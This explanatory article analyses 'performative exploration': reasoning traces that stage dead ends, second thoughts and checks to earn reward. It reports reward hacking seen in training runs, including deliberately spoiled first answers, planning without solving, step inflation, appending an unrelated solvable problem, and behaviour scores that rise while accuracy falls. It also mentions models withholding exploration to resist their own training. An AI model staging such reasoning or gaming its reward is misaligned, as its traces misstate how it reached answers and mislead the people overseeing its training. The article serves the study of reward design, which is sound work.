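# Performative exploration: when models stage dead ends and second thoughts to earn reward

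## What is performative exploration?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out their working before they give an answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Much of it reads like exploration, with the model raising an idea and dropping it, returning to an earlier step, or checking a result. Without some of these passages, the answer would have been different or less reliable. Performative exploration is written exploration that plays no part in reaching the answer. It matters most when developers reward exploration during training, because a model can then earn the reward by writing the kind of text that usually accompanies exploration, without trying anything.

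### How a reasoning trace earns reward

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used a template to tell the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The rest of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems, a program scored each attempt, and updates made high-scoring attempts more likely. The score gave equal weight to a correct final answer and proper use of the tags, and did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

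For each question, the model produced 16 attempts, which the update compared with one another. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which sets how strongly training makes it more or less likely. The advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 attempts use the tags properly and 4 reach the right answer. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The +1.73 applies to the whole attempt, so a pointless second look inside a right attempt gets the same push as the step that solved the problem.

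During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew much longer. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its reflections. A trace from an intermediate version contains the line "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," although the training offered no reward for such lines.

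An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer or result is right. It is easy to compute when a program can check answers, but it does not measure how the model reached them. *AudioRSI* (2026), a paper on models that reason about sound, points out that a lucky guess earns the same reward as careful analysis. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), such training encourages text that helps produce right answers, but does not require that text to be a valid derivation of them. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) add in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* that a reward on the last answer alone cannot distinguish a model that kept a right answer from one that abandoned it and then found it again. They report that this abandoning and recovering of right answers became more frequent under training for accuracy alone.

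A process reward scores a model's intermediate steps. Its standard form, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, with one term for each of the T steps, computed from the question and the trace so far. The scores can come from a fixed rule, a learned model, or a judge (usually another language model). Process rewards give denser feedback than a single score at the end, but they are easier to exploit if the designer specifies them badly. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Guo and colleagues had seen reward hacking of learned reward models in large-scale training, so they did not use such models for reasoning tasks.

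Exploration credit is any reward that a model receives because its trace shows alternatives tried, abandoned, reconsidered or checked. It is mostly given as a process reward, but it can also be part of a single overall score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes learned "outcome reward models" that take the complete response as input, including the trace. Such a reward model could learn to favour traces that look exploratory, even though it is meant to grade the result.

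### Why pay for a dead end?

Where an answer key exists, a developer can reward the answer and let the exploration look after itself. Open-ended research has no key, and much of what a good investigator does there ends in dead ends, lines of inquiry that someone tried and gave up. These have value. Suppose an engineer has four equally likely explanations for a fault. Ruling one out raises each of the others from 25% to 33%, which is progress, although nobody has found the fault yet. (Ruling out a fifth explanation that nobody believed leaves all four at 25%.)

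Records of failed attempts are also useful to other people. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that when a team keeps a failed experiment to itself, other teams may spend money repeating it. They expect more of this waste among AI research agents, since agents built on similar models will tend to reach the same dead ends. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that published papers leave out most failures and abandoned paths, so a model that learns from them sees few examples of when to drop a hypothesis. They cite a machine-learning model that trained on previously unpublished failed syntheses and chose better conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds than experienced chemists did.

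Current agents also seem to need encouragement to explore. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents in pilot runs explored too little and settled on an approach too quickly, so they were told to spend a minimum amount of time on early exploration. This was an instruction, not a reward, but it could become one, and a model might fill the time with exploration done for show. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research agents, directly scores whether agents recognize dead ends. In one task, five rounds of tuning have failed, the training curves have flattened, and the right move is to stop and try something else.

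So there are decent reasons to credit dead ends. But as Tomašev and colleagues say about paying for negative results, "subsidising an asset incentivises its overproduction". They worry that organisations would run large numbers of meaningless experiments to collect fees. Writing a dead end in a reasoning trace takes far less work than running a bad experiment.

### An honest trace and a staged one

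Here is an invented question. A straight fence is 60 metres long, with a post every 5 metres and a post at each end. How many posts does it have? An honest trace might run:

> Maybe it is 60 ÷ 5 = 12. But then a 10-metre fence would have 2 posts, and it needs 3, so that is out. There is one more post than there are gaps, so 13. Wait, do both ends get a post? The question says yes, so 13 stands. Check: 13 posts leave 12 gaps, and 12 × 5 = 60. Good.

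And a staged one:

> Maybe it is 60 × 5 = 300. But then a 10-metre fence would have 50 posts, and it needs 3, so that is out. There is one more post than there are gaps, so 13. Wait, is that really right? Thinking it over again, yes, so 13 stands. Check: 12 gaps and one more post, and 12 + 1 = 13. Good.

A judge that counts alternatives, second thoughts and checks would score both traces the same. In the honest trace, the model seriously considers 12, the mistake people actually make, and uses the 10-metre fence to rule it out. The 300 in the other trace is a staged hypothesis, one the model never considered and writes down only to reject, like the engineer's fifth explanation.

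The two uses of "wait" differ in a similar way. In one, the model names a doubt about the ends of the fence and rereads the question to resolve it. If the fence in the question had bare ends, the answer would have been 11. The other is a ritual reconsideration, in which the model questions its answer without naming anything that might be wrong with it, then accepts it again.

The last line of the staged trace is an unneeded check. It repeats the addition that produced 13, so it would only catch a slip in adding 1 to 12. If the idea of "one more post than gaps" were mistaken, the addition would still give 13. Multiplying the number of gaps by their length is a better check, because an answer of 12 posts would have given 55 metres and exposed the error.

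The wording is only a clue, though. A model that has seen many fence problems could settle on 13 before writing anything and still produce the same text as the honest version. The 12 would then be as staged as the 300. The first trace is honest because 12 was still a possible answer when the model wrote it, which the text alone does not show.

### Would it have mattered had it failed?

A check that leaves the answer unchanged is not necessarily fake, because nearly all good checks do the same. Suppose a model's first answer is right 90 times in 100, and its check catches half of the wrong answers and never flags a right one. The check then passes 95 answers and flags 5. If the model corrects all five, accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, even though the check left the answer unchanged in 95 of the 100 traces.

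The better test is whether the check would have changed the answer had it failed. For that, the check must be more likely to fail when the answer is wrong than when it is right, and the model must revise its answer when the check fails. A reader can often judge the first condition from the text, as with the two fence checks. The second is harder to judge, because a model might calculate 55 metres, remark that this is close enough, and keep its 12 posts. When the check passes, the trace doesn't show whether the model would have ignored a failure.

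The same question applies to hypotheses and reconsiderations. Would the model have adopted its first idea if the 10-metre fence had matched it? It quite possibly would have if the idea was 12, but surely not if it was 300.

### Idle, settled or paid for

People who call a passage performative may be making any of these claims:

- The step changed nothing.
- The model had already settled on its answer when it wrote the step.
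- The model learned to write the step because training paid for it.

A model can take an idle step before it has settled on an answer, and it can run a useful check after it has settled. For example, a model still undecided between 12 and 13 may pause to reject 300, which does not help it choose. A model that has settled on 13 may still multiply out the gaps, and that check is useful because a result of 55 metres could have overturned the answer.

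A step games the reward only if it is idle and the model was rewarded for writing it. If a developer rewards checks and the model learns to write checks that catch errors, the reward has worked as intended. A step can also be idle, and come after the model has settled on an answer, without any reward for writing it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward had no term for second thoughts, yet the model wrote "wait" more often as training went on. Guo and colleagues report that its successor, DeepSeek-R1, still overthinks simple questions. Such idle text may be a habit picked up from human writing, or training may have reinforced it because it appeared in attempts that happened to be right.

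Evidence that a step was idle, or that the model had settled on an answer before writing it, is therefore relevant to gaming but doesn't establish it. Establishing it requires examining the training. The most direct evidence would come from training the same model with and without credit for exploration, and finding that idle steps become more common only with the credit. Gaming doesn't require an intention to deceive. The term describes the result of training, which reinforces whatever text earns reward.

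In the research literature, "performative" mostly means that the model settled on its answer early. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) used the word in a study of trace length, but it is now usually used as in *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), for a model that is strongly confident of its answer and keeps writing without revealing it. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) follows this usage and checks whether the final answer is already about as probable after part of the trace as after the whole. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) also start from timing. They caution that their label for the late steps, "confabulated", only describes a pattern in time, and they run a separate experiment that replaces the text of those steps to test whether the answer needed them.

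None of this research on timing claims that a model is performing for reward. *Reasoning Theater*, a plain-language account on the website of Goodfire, the company behind the Boppana paper, says the researchers do not mean to ascribe deception. It adds that if only accuracy counts, it may be rational for a model to keep reasoning when it is already confident. The arithmetic of the passing check is consistent with this, since a model that is right 90% of the time can still gain from looking again.

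*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "exploration hacking" for a different behavior, in which a model strategically alters its exploration, typically by withholding it, to resist or steer its own training.

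## Why would a reward for dead ends teach a model to stage them?

If staged and real dead ends earn the same reward, training will tend to produce staged ones because they are easier to generate. A model can stage a dead end in a sentence or two, while a real one requires a wrong idea worth following, which won't come up on every question, and enough work to show that the idea fails. The strength of this tendency depends on the reward and the training algorithm.

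### A bonus for each abandoned hypothesis

The simplest exploration credit adds a fixed bonus to an outcome reward:

R = c + b × n

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of hypotheses the model raises and then abandons in the trace, and b is the bonus for each. This example uses b = 0.1 and four policies, or ways of responding that a model could learn. The accuracies are invented.

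| Policy | Right answers | Dead ends per trace | Average reward without bonus | Average reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 70% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Explore honestly | 80% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Answer directly, stage three dead ends | 70% | 3 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Explore honestly, stage three more | 80% | 4 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

As the designer wanted, the bonus doubles the lead of honest exploration over direct answering, from 0.10 to 0.20. But it also makes staging earn more than honest exploration. This happens whenever the bonus for the extra dead ends exceeds the value of the accuracy lost by not exploring. Here the extra bonus is 0.2 and the lost accuracy is worth 0.1.

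A smaller bonus doesn't solve this. At b = 0.04, honest exploration earns 0.84 and three staged dead ends earn 0.82, but a fourth staged dead end brings the total to 0.86, and a long trace has room for dozens. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in process rewards that are summed over steps, where the possible total grows with the number of steps and so invites reward hacking. Capping the number of rewarded dead ends would limit how much staging can earn, but the policy in the last row would still beat plain honest exploration for any positive bonus, unless the honest trace had already reached the cap. A small, capped bonus might therefore preserve real exploration but still lead the model to pad the trace.

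Giving the bonus only when the answer is right changes little: the four policies then earn 0.70, 0.88, 0.91 and 1.12, in the same order as before. A length penalty is another obvious fix, but it would penalize real dead ends more than staged ones. If a staged dead end takes 30 words and a real one takes 300, the penalty must be about 0.33 per 100 words to cancel a bonus of 0.1 for the staged one. At that rate, the penalty for a real dead end is 1.0, which equals the reward for a right answer.

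### When every answer is right

These averages show which policy earns the most reward. How strongly training pushes towards that policy depends on the advantages. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scales advantages by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how small bonuses affect training.

In a group of four correct attempts with bonuses of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, the rewards are 1, 1, 1.1 and 1.3, with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.122. The advantages are about −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63. If every bonus were ten times smaller, the mean would fall to 1.01 and the standard deviation to about 0.0122, but the advantages would be the same. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which matters only for bonuses about as tiny.) Without any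 bonus, the four rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the group, but even a very small bonus trains it to write more abandoned hypotheses.

The bonus has less effect in a group with mixed results. If two attempts are right, one with a bonus of 0.3 and one with none, and two are wrong with no bonus, the advantages are about +1.24, +0.73, −0.98 and −0.98. The gap between the two right attempts is only 0.51, compared with 2.45 for the same bonus in the all-right group. With a bonus of 0.03, the gap shrinks to 0.06.

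So the bonus has the most influence where exploration is least needed. On a hard question, where trying alternatives could decide whether the model succeeds, correctness dominates the comparison. When the model gets an easy question right every time, only the bonus separates its attempts, and it mostly rewards dead ends the model didn't need. The bonus is also the only difference when every attempt is wrong, unless the designer gives it only for right answers.

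Groups in which every attempt is right also become more common as the model improves. With 16 independent attempts per question, a model that is right 90% of the time produces such a group on about 19% of questions. The figure rises to 44% at 95% accuracy and 85% at 99%. A bonus that looked harmless early in training, when most groups were mixed, can later determine most of the updates.

Other algorithms weaken this effect. For outcome rewards, Cheng and colleagues subtract the average of the other attempts and do not divide by the spread. The four right answers then have advantages of −0.13, −0.13, 0 and +0.27, and a bonus ten times smaller gives a push ten times weaker. The push is still in the same direction, because the four rewards differ only in the bonus. Many training runs also penalise the model for drifting from a reference model, which should slow the change.

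### Spoiling an answer in order to correct it

Rewards for correction invite a different kind of staging. Imagine that a model answers a question twice, and let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. The designer gives the first answer a weight w, the second a weight of 1, and adds a bonus α for improvement:

R = w·r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

A model that is right both times earns w + 1. If it deliberately gets the first answer wrong and then corrects it, it earns 1 + α. Staging the error therefore earns more reward when α is greater than w, assuming the model can reliably correct itself.

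SCoRe, a well-known training method, has a bonus of this form. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it trains a model to answer, read an instruction that there might be an error in its solution, and answer again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts had produced a model that seldom changed its answer. Improving a poor first answer and giving the best possible first answer worked equally well on the training questions, and the model learned to give its best answer first. To discourage this, SCoRe adds the bonus α(r₂ − r₁) to the second attempt's reward, where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the first and second answers. The paper recommends an α above 1 and uses 10.

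Added up over both attempts, with w = 1, the SCoRe reward gives these totals:

| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

On these totals, a model that could have been right twice would gain from getting the first attempt wrong on purpose, even if it recovered only one time in five, since a fifth of 11 is 2.2.

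But SCoRe does not train the first attempt on the total reward. Kumar and colleagues credit each attempt only with its own immediate reward, so the bonus reinforces the second attempt, and the first is rewarded only for being right. More generally, let w be the reward for a right first answer, α the bonus for correcting a wrong one, and γ, the discount factor, the share of the second attempt's reward that counts towards the first. If the second answer will be right either way, a right first answer earns w + γ and a spoiled one earns γ(1 + α), so spoiling earns more when γα is greater than w. SCoRe sets γ to 0, so that can never happen. The paper also reports a trial with γ = 0.8 and α = 1, where γα is 0.8 and spoiling still earns less. The model in that trial went back to leaving its answers unchanged. With γ = 0.8 and the usual α of 10, γα would be 8, and spoiling would earn much more.

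The paper warns about the opposite failure, a model that never corrects anything, and its results show little sign of staged errors. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 60.0% of first answers were right both with and without the bonus, up from 52.6% before training. If the bonus had taught the model to spoil its first answers, that figure should have been lower with the bonus. Second answers reached 64.4% with the bonus and 62.6% without. On HumanEval, a programming test, first answers did fall from 53.7% before training to 52.4% after, but that is a difference of only about two of the test's 164 problems.

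Abbasloo and Cheng later trained two other models with SCoRe, again with α = 10. First-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% on Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% on Gemma-2 9B. Most of their other training methods brought Gemma to about 37%. Mild spoiling of first answers could explain that gap, but so could the fact that SCoRe, by design, keeps first answers close to those of the untrained model for half of the run.

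Abbasloo and Cheng's method has a model argue against its first answer before giving a final one. They treat spoiling the first answer as a real danger, having seen it in their own code, but their reward weights leave little to gain from it. A right first answer earns 1. A right final answer also earns 1, or 2 if both the first answer and the opposing argument's answer were wrong. Spoiling therefore gives up a certain 1 to regain at most 1, and it regains nothing when the opposing argument's answer is right.

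### The bicycle that rode in circles

This problem predates language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and steer it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

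An extra reward meant to guide learning is called a shaping reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when adding one is safe. They assign each state s of the task a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay for each move from s to s′ according to the change:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever potential the designer chooses, the same policies are optimal with and without this extra reward. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task.

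*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the paper of the same name, gives an example in which a rider loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. The designer then adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the rider gains 1 point each time it goes back and forth. Over a long enough ride, this earns more than finishing. If the designer instead uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route, a step back also loses the 3 points that the step forward gained. Going back and forth then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

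For a reasoning trace, a natural potential is the model's chance of reaching the right answer, given the question and what it has written so far. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards along a trace add up to the final potential minus the initial one, because the intermediate potentials cancel. Suppose a model with a 90% chance of success writes a staged error that cuts the chance to 30%, then corrects it and returns to 90%. It loses 0.6 and then gains 0.6, so it nets zero. A bonus for corrections alone would reward the recovery without penalizing the drop, which is the same mistake as in the bicycle example.

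SCoRe's bonus is the change in potential from the first answer to the second. The total reward includes no matching penalty for dropping to a wrong first answer. With that penalty, the first answer would cancel out of the bonus, and deliberately getting it wrong would only lose the model w.

This scheme still rewards real progress. For the engineer with four equally likely explanations, ruling out the first earns about 0.08, because the chance of guessing right rises from 0.25 to 0.33. Ruling out the second adds 0.17 and the third 0.50, so the full search earns 0.75. An engineer who found the cause at the first attempt would also earn 0.75, so the scheme gives no incentive to prolong the search. In the group of four right answers, all four traces would start at the same chance and end at 1, so they would earn the same shaping total and have advantages of zero.

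This protection also limits what the shaping reward can encourage. Summed over a whole trace, the shaping reward equals the outcome reward minus a constant. It can speed up learning by rewarding a useful step immediately, but it can't make exploration worth more than its contribution to the answer. If a developer values a dead end because it will save other researchers from repeating it, this kind of shaping won't reward that benefit.

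### What a judge cannot read

Someone or something also has to estimate the chance of success. Suppose a language model is diagnosing the engineer's problem, with the same four explanations, and a judge makes the estimate from the text alone. The judge puts the chance of a right answer at 0.25, reads a passage that rules out the first explanation, and raises the estimate to 0.33. If the model had taken that explanation seriously, the credit of 0.08 is fair. If the model already knew the explanation was false, its chance was 0.33 before and after the passage, so the passage should earn no credit. The text may be the same in both cases, and then no judge working from the text alone can score them differently.

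Potential-based rewards limit the problem because the judge's estimates still cancel over the whole trace, so the model can't raise its total by inventing more explanations to reject. The problem arises when a designer adds a reward for real exploration on top of the reward for the answer. A judge that sees only the text will give the same reward to a good imitation, and the model can write one for every question, even when it had no wrong ideas to abandon. A stricter judge would catch the fence with 300 posts but would probably miss the staged 12, so training against it would favour similarly plausible staged hypotheses. Estimating the model's own chance of success, by having it answer from different points in the trace, comes closer to measuring whether the exploration helped.

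Economists call this a problem of unobserved effort. Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) models a worker who can shirk, use a familiar method or try a new one, while the employer sees only success or failure. Failure is poor evidence that the worker honestly tried something new, since shirkers fail too. Manso finds that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure, and may even reward it, but also pays for long-run success.

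An invented example shows why the second part, the reward for later success, matters. Suppose a new method fails at first 80% of the time, and shirking fails 95% of the time. Paying $10 per failure gives the explorer $8 on average and the shirker $9.50. If later success also earns $50, and 40% of explorers and 5% of shirkers achieve it, the explorer averages $28 and the shirker $12.

The later payment works because shirkers seldom succeed. But a language model that already knows the answer can skip the exploration and still succeed, so rewarding the right answer doesn't distinguish it from a model that really searched. Manso's approach fits better in open-ended research, where a model is less likely to know the result in advance, but the developer may have to wait a long time to find out whether the work succeeded.

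## Has this gaming been observed in training?

Several teams have observed models exploiting rewards for how they work through problems. The models split their steps into smaller ones, planned without solving, or behaved more diligently while getting fewer answers right. Few of these rewards were for exploration itself. The closest report describes a model that made answers wrong so that it could correct them, but it gives the least detail.

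### Spoiled first answers

In an appendix on reward hacking, Abbasloo and Cheng mention the spoiled first answers they saw in their code. They don't report how often these occurred, which model produced them, or which version of the reward was in use, so their account shows that training can produce staged errors but not how readily it does.

In their method, the model must also rule on the argument against its first answer before it gives a final one. Leaving out penalties for badly formatted output, the full reward is:

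R = β·s + 0.4·v + t − 0.5·p

The variable t is 1 if the first answer is right, s is 1 if the final answer is right, and v is 1 if the model correctly judges whether the opposing argument's answer is right. The penalty p is 1 if the model abandons a right first answer, or if it gives a wrong final answer when the opposing answer was right. β is 2 when the first answer and the opposing answer are both wrong, and 1 otherwise.

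The main cases are below. The ruling is correct in all of them except the last, where the model accepts a bad argument.

| First answer | Opposing answer | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

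Keeping a right answer and correcting a wrong one both earn 2.4 points. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer first can therefore at best break even, and it loses 2 points if it fails to correct the answer.

The margin is smaller for a model that can't yet reliably defend a right answer. In tests before training, Qwen3-8B kept its right answers against wrong challenges only 53.3% of the time. At that rate, a right first answer that faces a wrong challenge earns about 1.5 on average, compared with 1.4 for a spoiled answer that the opposing argument corrects.

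Abbasloo and Cheng checked whether their finished models had sacrificed accuracy on the first answer. On Qwen3-8B, first answers were right 55.6% of the time, slightly more often than under any other training method they tried. On Gemma-2 9B the figure was 36.9%, close to the best of the other methods. They call this a control, not a result, because every method raised first-answer accuracy. They also checked whether the models took another shortcut by copying the opposing answer. The final answer matched the opposing one 69% of the time when training rewarded only the first answer, and 39% to 42% of the time when it also rewarded correct rulings.

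In another test, which bears more directly on staged errors, they had 17 challengers dispute the models' answers to 327 questions. When the model's first answer and the challenger's were both wrong, the trained Qwen model reached the right answer 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.5% before training. For Gemma, the figure fell from 10.1% to 3.8%. A model that often gave wrong answers on purpose, despite knowing the right ones, should have corrected far more of them. The finished models don't seem to have this habit, whatever happened earlier in their code.

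### Planning without solving

Cheng and colleagues documented a much more dramatic failure. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a large set of human judgements about whether individual steps in mathematical solutions are correct. They used this reward model to score each step that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote during its own training. Each step's credit was its own score plus the scores of all later steps.

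Training collapsed at step 25, and the model fell into a pattern called "only thinking, not solving". In one example, it had to find the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which is 12. It wrote seven neatly headed steps in which it proposed some identities, suggested converting cotangents to tangents, and ended with a plan to add up the results, but it never calculated anything.

A trace from training shows how the reward encouraged this. It has three steps of general thinking, then six solution steps, some of them wrong. Before any adjustment for the other attempts, summing the scores gave the thinking steps advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82. All six solution steps had negative advantages, as low as −1.24. Even the first solution step, which the reward model scored at about 0.90, had an advantage of −0.17 because of the errors that followed. Training on this trace therefore pushed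 the model towards general thinking and away from writing out solutions.

The reward model probably scored the thinking highly because a plan without numbers gives an error-checker little to mark wrong. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30. Adding an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

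The remedy was to value a trace by its worst step. If the scores are r₁ to r_n and step w has the lowest, the credit for step t is:

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) for t ≤ w, and 0 for t > w

Steps before the worst one share responsibility for leading to it, and steps after it get no credit. In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by reweighting each score and then adding up the results as before:

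r_i* = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

The smaller T is, the more weight the lowest score gets. They used T = 0.1 in their main experiments.

Suppose the steps of a trace score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Adding three padded steps at 0.9 each would raise the sum from 2.3 to 5.0 but leave the minimum at 0.6. The reweighted total would rise only from about 0.64 to 0.67, so padding would add about 0.03 instead of the 2.7 it adds to the sum. In the nine-step trace from training, the new rule made every advantage negative, with the largest reduction at the first wrong step.

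With this change, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the benchmark average reached 49.3, compared with 48.3 for training on right answers alone. The reward model was still exploitable, and at about step 270 the model being trained began to get high scores for empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Happy Birthday." Adding an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems kept training stable, and the average rose to 53.3. The same addition had not stabilized the summed version.

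Cheng and colleagues meant to reward correct steps, not exploration, and the model found a kind of text that scored well without doing the work. The comparison is unusually informative because the behaviour changed when they changed how the scores were combined. They also point out that learning a rewarded pattern isn't always bad, since backtracking and verification can improve reasoning.

However, their remedy may also penalise real exploration. If a model tries an idea that scores −0.5 and then drops it, the minimum for the whole trace is −0.5, however good the other steps are. To prevent this, the reward model would need to distinguish a wrong idea that is openly abandoned from an error in the solution.

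### Nineteen steps become thirty-nine

Averaging the scores limits how much a long trace can earn, but it leaves room for another kind of padding. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested several rewards with the same reward model, which comments on each step of a solution and then gives a verdict on the whole. One of the rewards was:

R = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

Here n is the number of steps, k is the number the reward model marks as correct, and y is 1 if it accepts the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to break simple operations into many small steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 by training step 270, with basic additions spread over several intermediate calculations. Rahman and colleagues call this step inflation.

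Splitting steps raises the reward only when the reward model marks some steps as wrong, because the extra correct steps dilute them. If every step is correct, k/n is already 1. With two wrong steps, going from 19 steps to 39 raises k/n from 17/19 to 37/39, which adds about 0.02 to the reward. That is tiny beside the 0.6 for the verdict, but like small bonuses for dead ends, it can steer training when all the attempts in a group get the same verdict. This reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four compared.

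Step counts grew even more under a method meant to assign credit more carefully. It filtered out correct steps in failed solutions and wrong steps in successful ones, so that they didn't affect the model's updates. As padding made the solutions longer, the reward model evaluated them poorly and marked few steps as wrong, which left the filter with little to remove.

A third reward had the opposite effect, and the model learned to pack its whole solution into a single step. The reward gave each step +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps in its solution, then compared that value with those of all the other steps in the group. In a solution with ten correct steps, each step gets 0.1, while the only step of a correct one-step solution gets 1. Cheng and colleagues had seen a similar result when they compared step scores in a way that penalised longer lists of steps. Their model stopped using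 the double line breaks that separated steps.

Rahman and colleagues also describe a cruder exploit in runs without strict formatting rules. After failing at the question, the model added an unrelated problem it could solve, and the reward model scored that one instead. Training rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 steps for two kinds of reward model, while accuracy on competition problems fell to nearly zero. The researchers stopped this by requiring exactly one answer and no text after it.

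Their simplest working reward used only the reward model's final verdict and those formatting rules. Training with it gave an average accuracy of 41.1% across three competition benchmarks, compared with 38% for training on the true answers. Rewarding steps separately was therefore not necessary for progress, although a version of the credit filter did better, at 44.0%.

Step inflation resembles exploration credit more than planning without solving does, because the model learned to produce more of what the reward counted. Rahman and colleagues' reward counted correct steps, and a reward that counted rejected alternatives would use much the same formula.

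### Better behaviour, worse answers

Some rewards credit the way a model goes about its work, without counting steps. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool, using this reward:

R = f + a

The first term, f, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the answer matches the reference. The second, a, adds up several scores for behaviour. The model gains points when its answer is supported by the passages it found and loses points for making many tool calls, repeating searches or writing calls the tool can't parse.

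At step 500, the model gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and roughly 88% of answers counted as supported, but the share of exactly right answers had fallen to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302, as responses grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

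The reward rose while the answers got worse. According to Verma, this happened because the model could earn the behavioural points without being right, and those points were easier to earn. Verma also writes that the model learned to search a lot, but the timeline shows only about one query per question at step 1,000, which is what a penalty on tool calls would encourage.

Verma then made the behavioural points depend on the answer:

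R = f + g(f) × a, where g(f) = f / (1 + e^(−f))

The factor g(f) acts as a gate, with a value of 0 for a completely wrong answer, about 0.31 for a half match and 0.73 for a full one. If the model's behaviour is worth 0.4, a wrong answer now earns nothing instead of the previous 0.4, a half match earns about 0.62, and a right answer earns about 1.29. Verma chose a smooth gate over an all-or-nothing one so that the model could still learn from nearly right answers, and reports that the hacking stopped.

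A gate like this stops a model from sacrificing right answers to earn reward for good behaviour. But if the behavioural term rewarded abandoned hypotheses, the model would still gain by adding staged ones to its right answers on easy questions.

The gate also removes penalties when the answer is wrong. If wasteful searching lowers a to −0.2, a wrong answer earns 0 with the gate instead of −0.2, so the model has no incentive to search efficiently on questions it is likely to get wrong. And the gate requires a reference answer, which open-ended research doesn't have.

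Verma's reward resembles exploration credit in that it judges how the model investigates, but it gives positive points for using evidence rather than for trying alternatives. Verma's findings are also less well supported than those from the comparisons by Cheng and Rahman, because they come from one line of training runs.

### Rerunning the same test

Developers may want to reward a software agent for testing a fix, seeing it fail and trying again. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's work into stages and reward each stage that meets its stated conditions. Code checks some conditions, and a language model judges the rest. They write that if a condition calls for repeated attempts to fix and retest something, an agent could mislead the judge by running the same test command several times.

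This would be an unneeded check written for reward, which is very close to performative exploration. But Wang and colleagues introduce it as something a model "may learn". Later in the same passage they refer to commonly observed hacking strategies, but they don't describe a run in which an agent did this, so it is best treated as an anticipated exploit.

Their safeguard is a penalty-only reward. Simple programs inspect each tool call for patterns such as consecutive repetition and commands that do nothing. A flagged call gets −1, and any other call gets 0. Since the best possible score is 0, an agent can't build up reward by making more calls that pass inspection.

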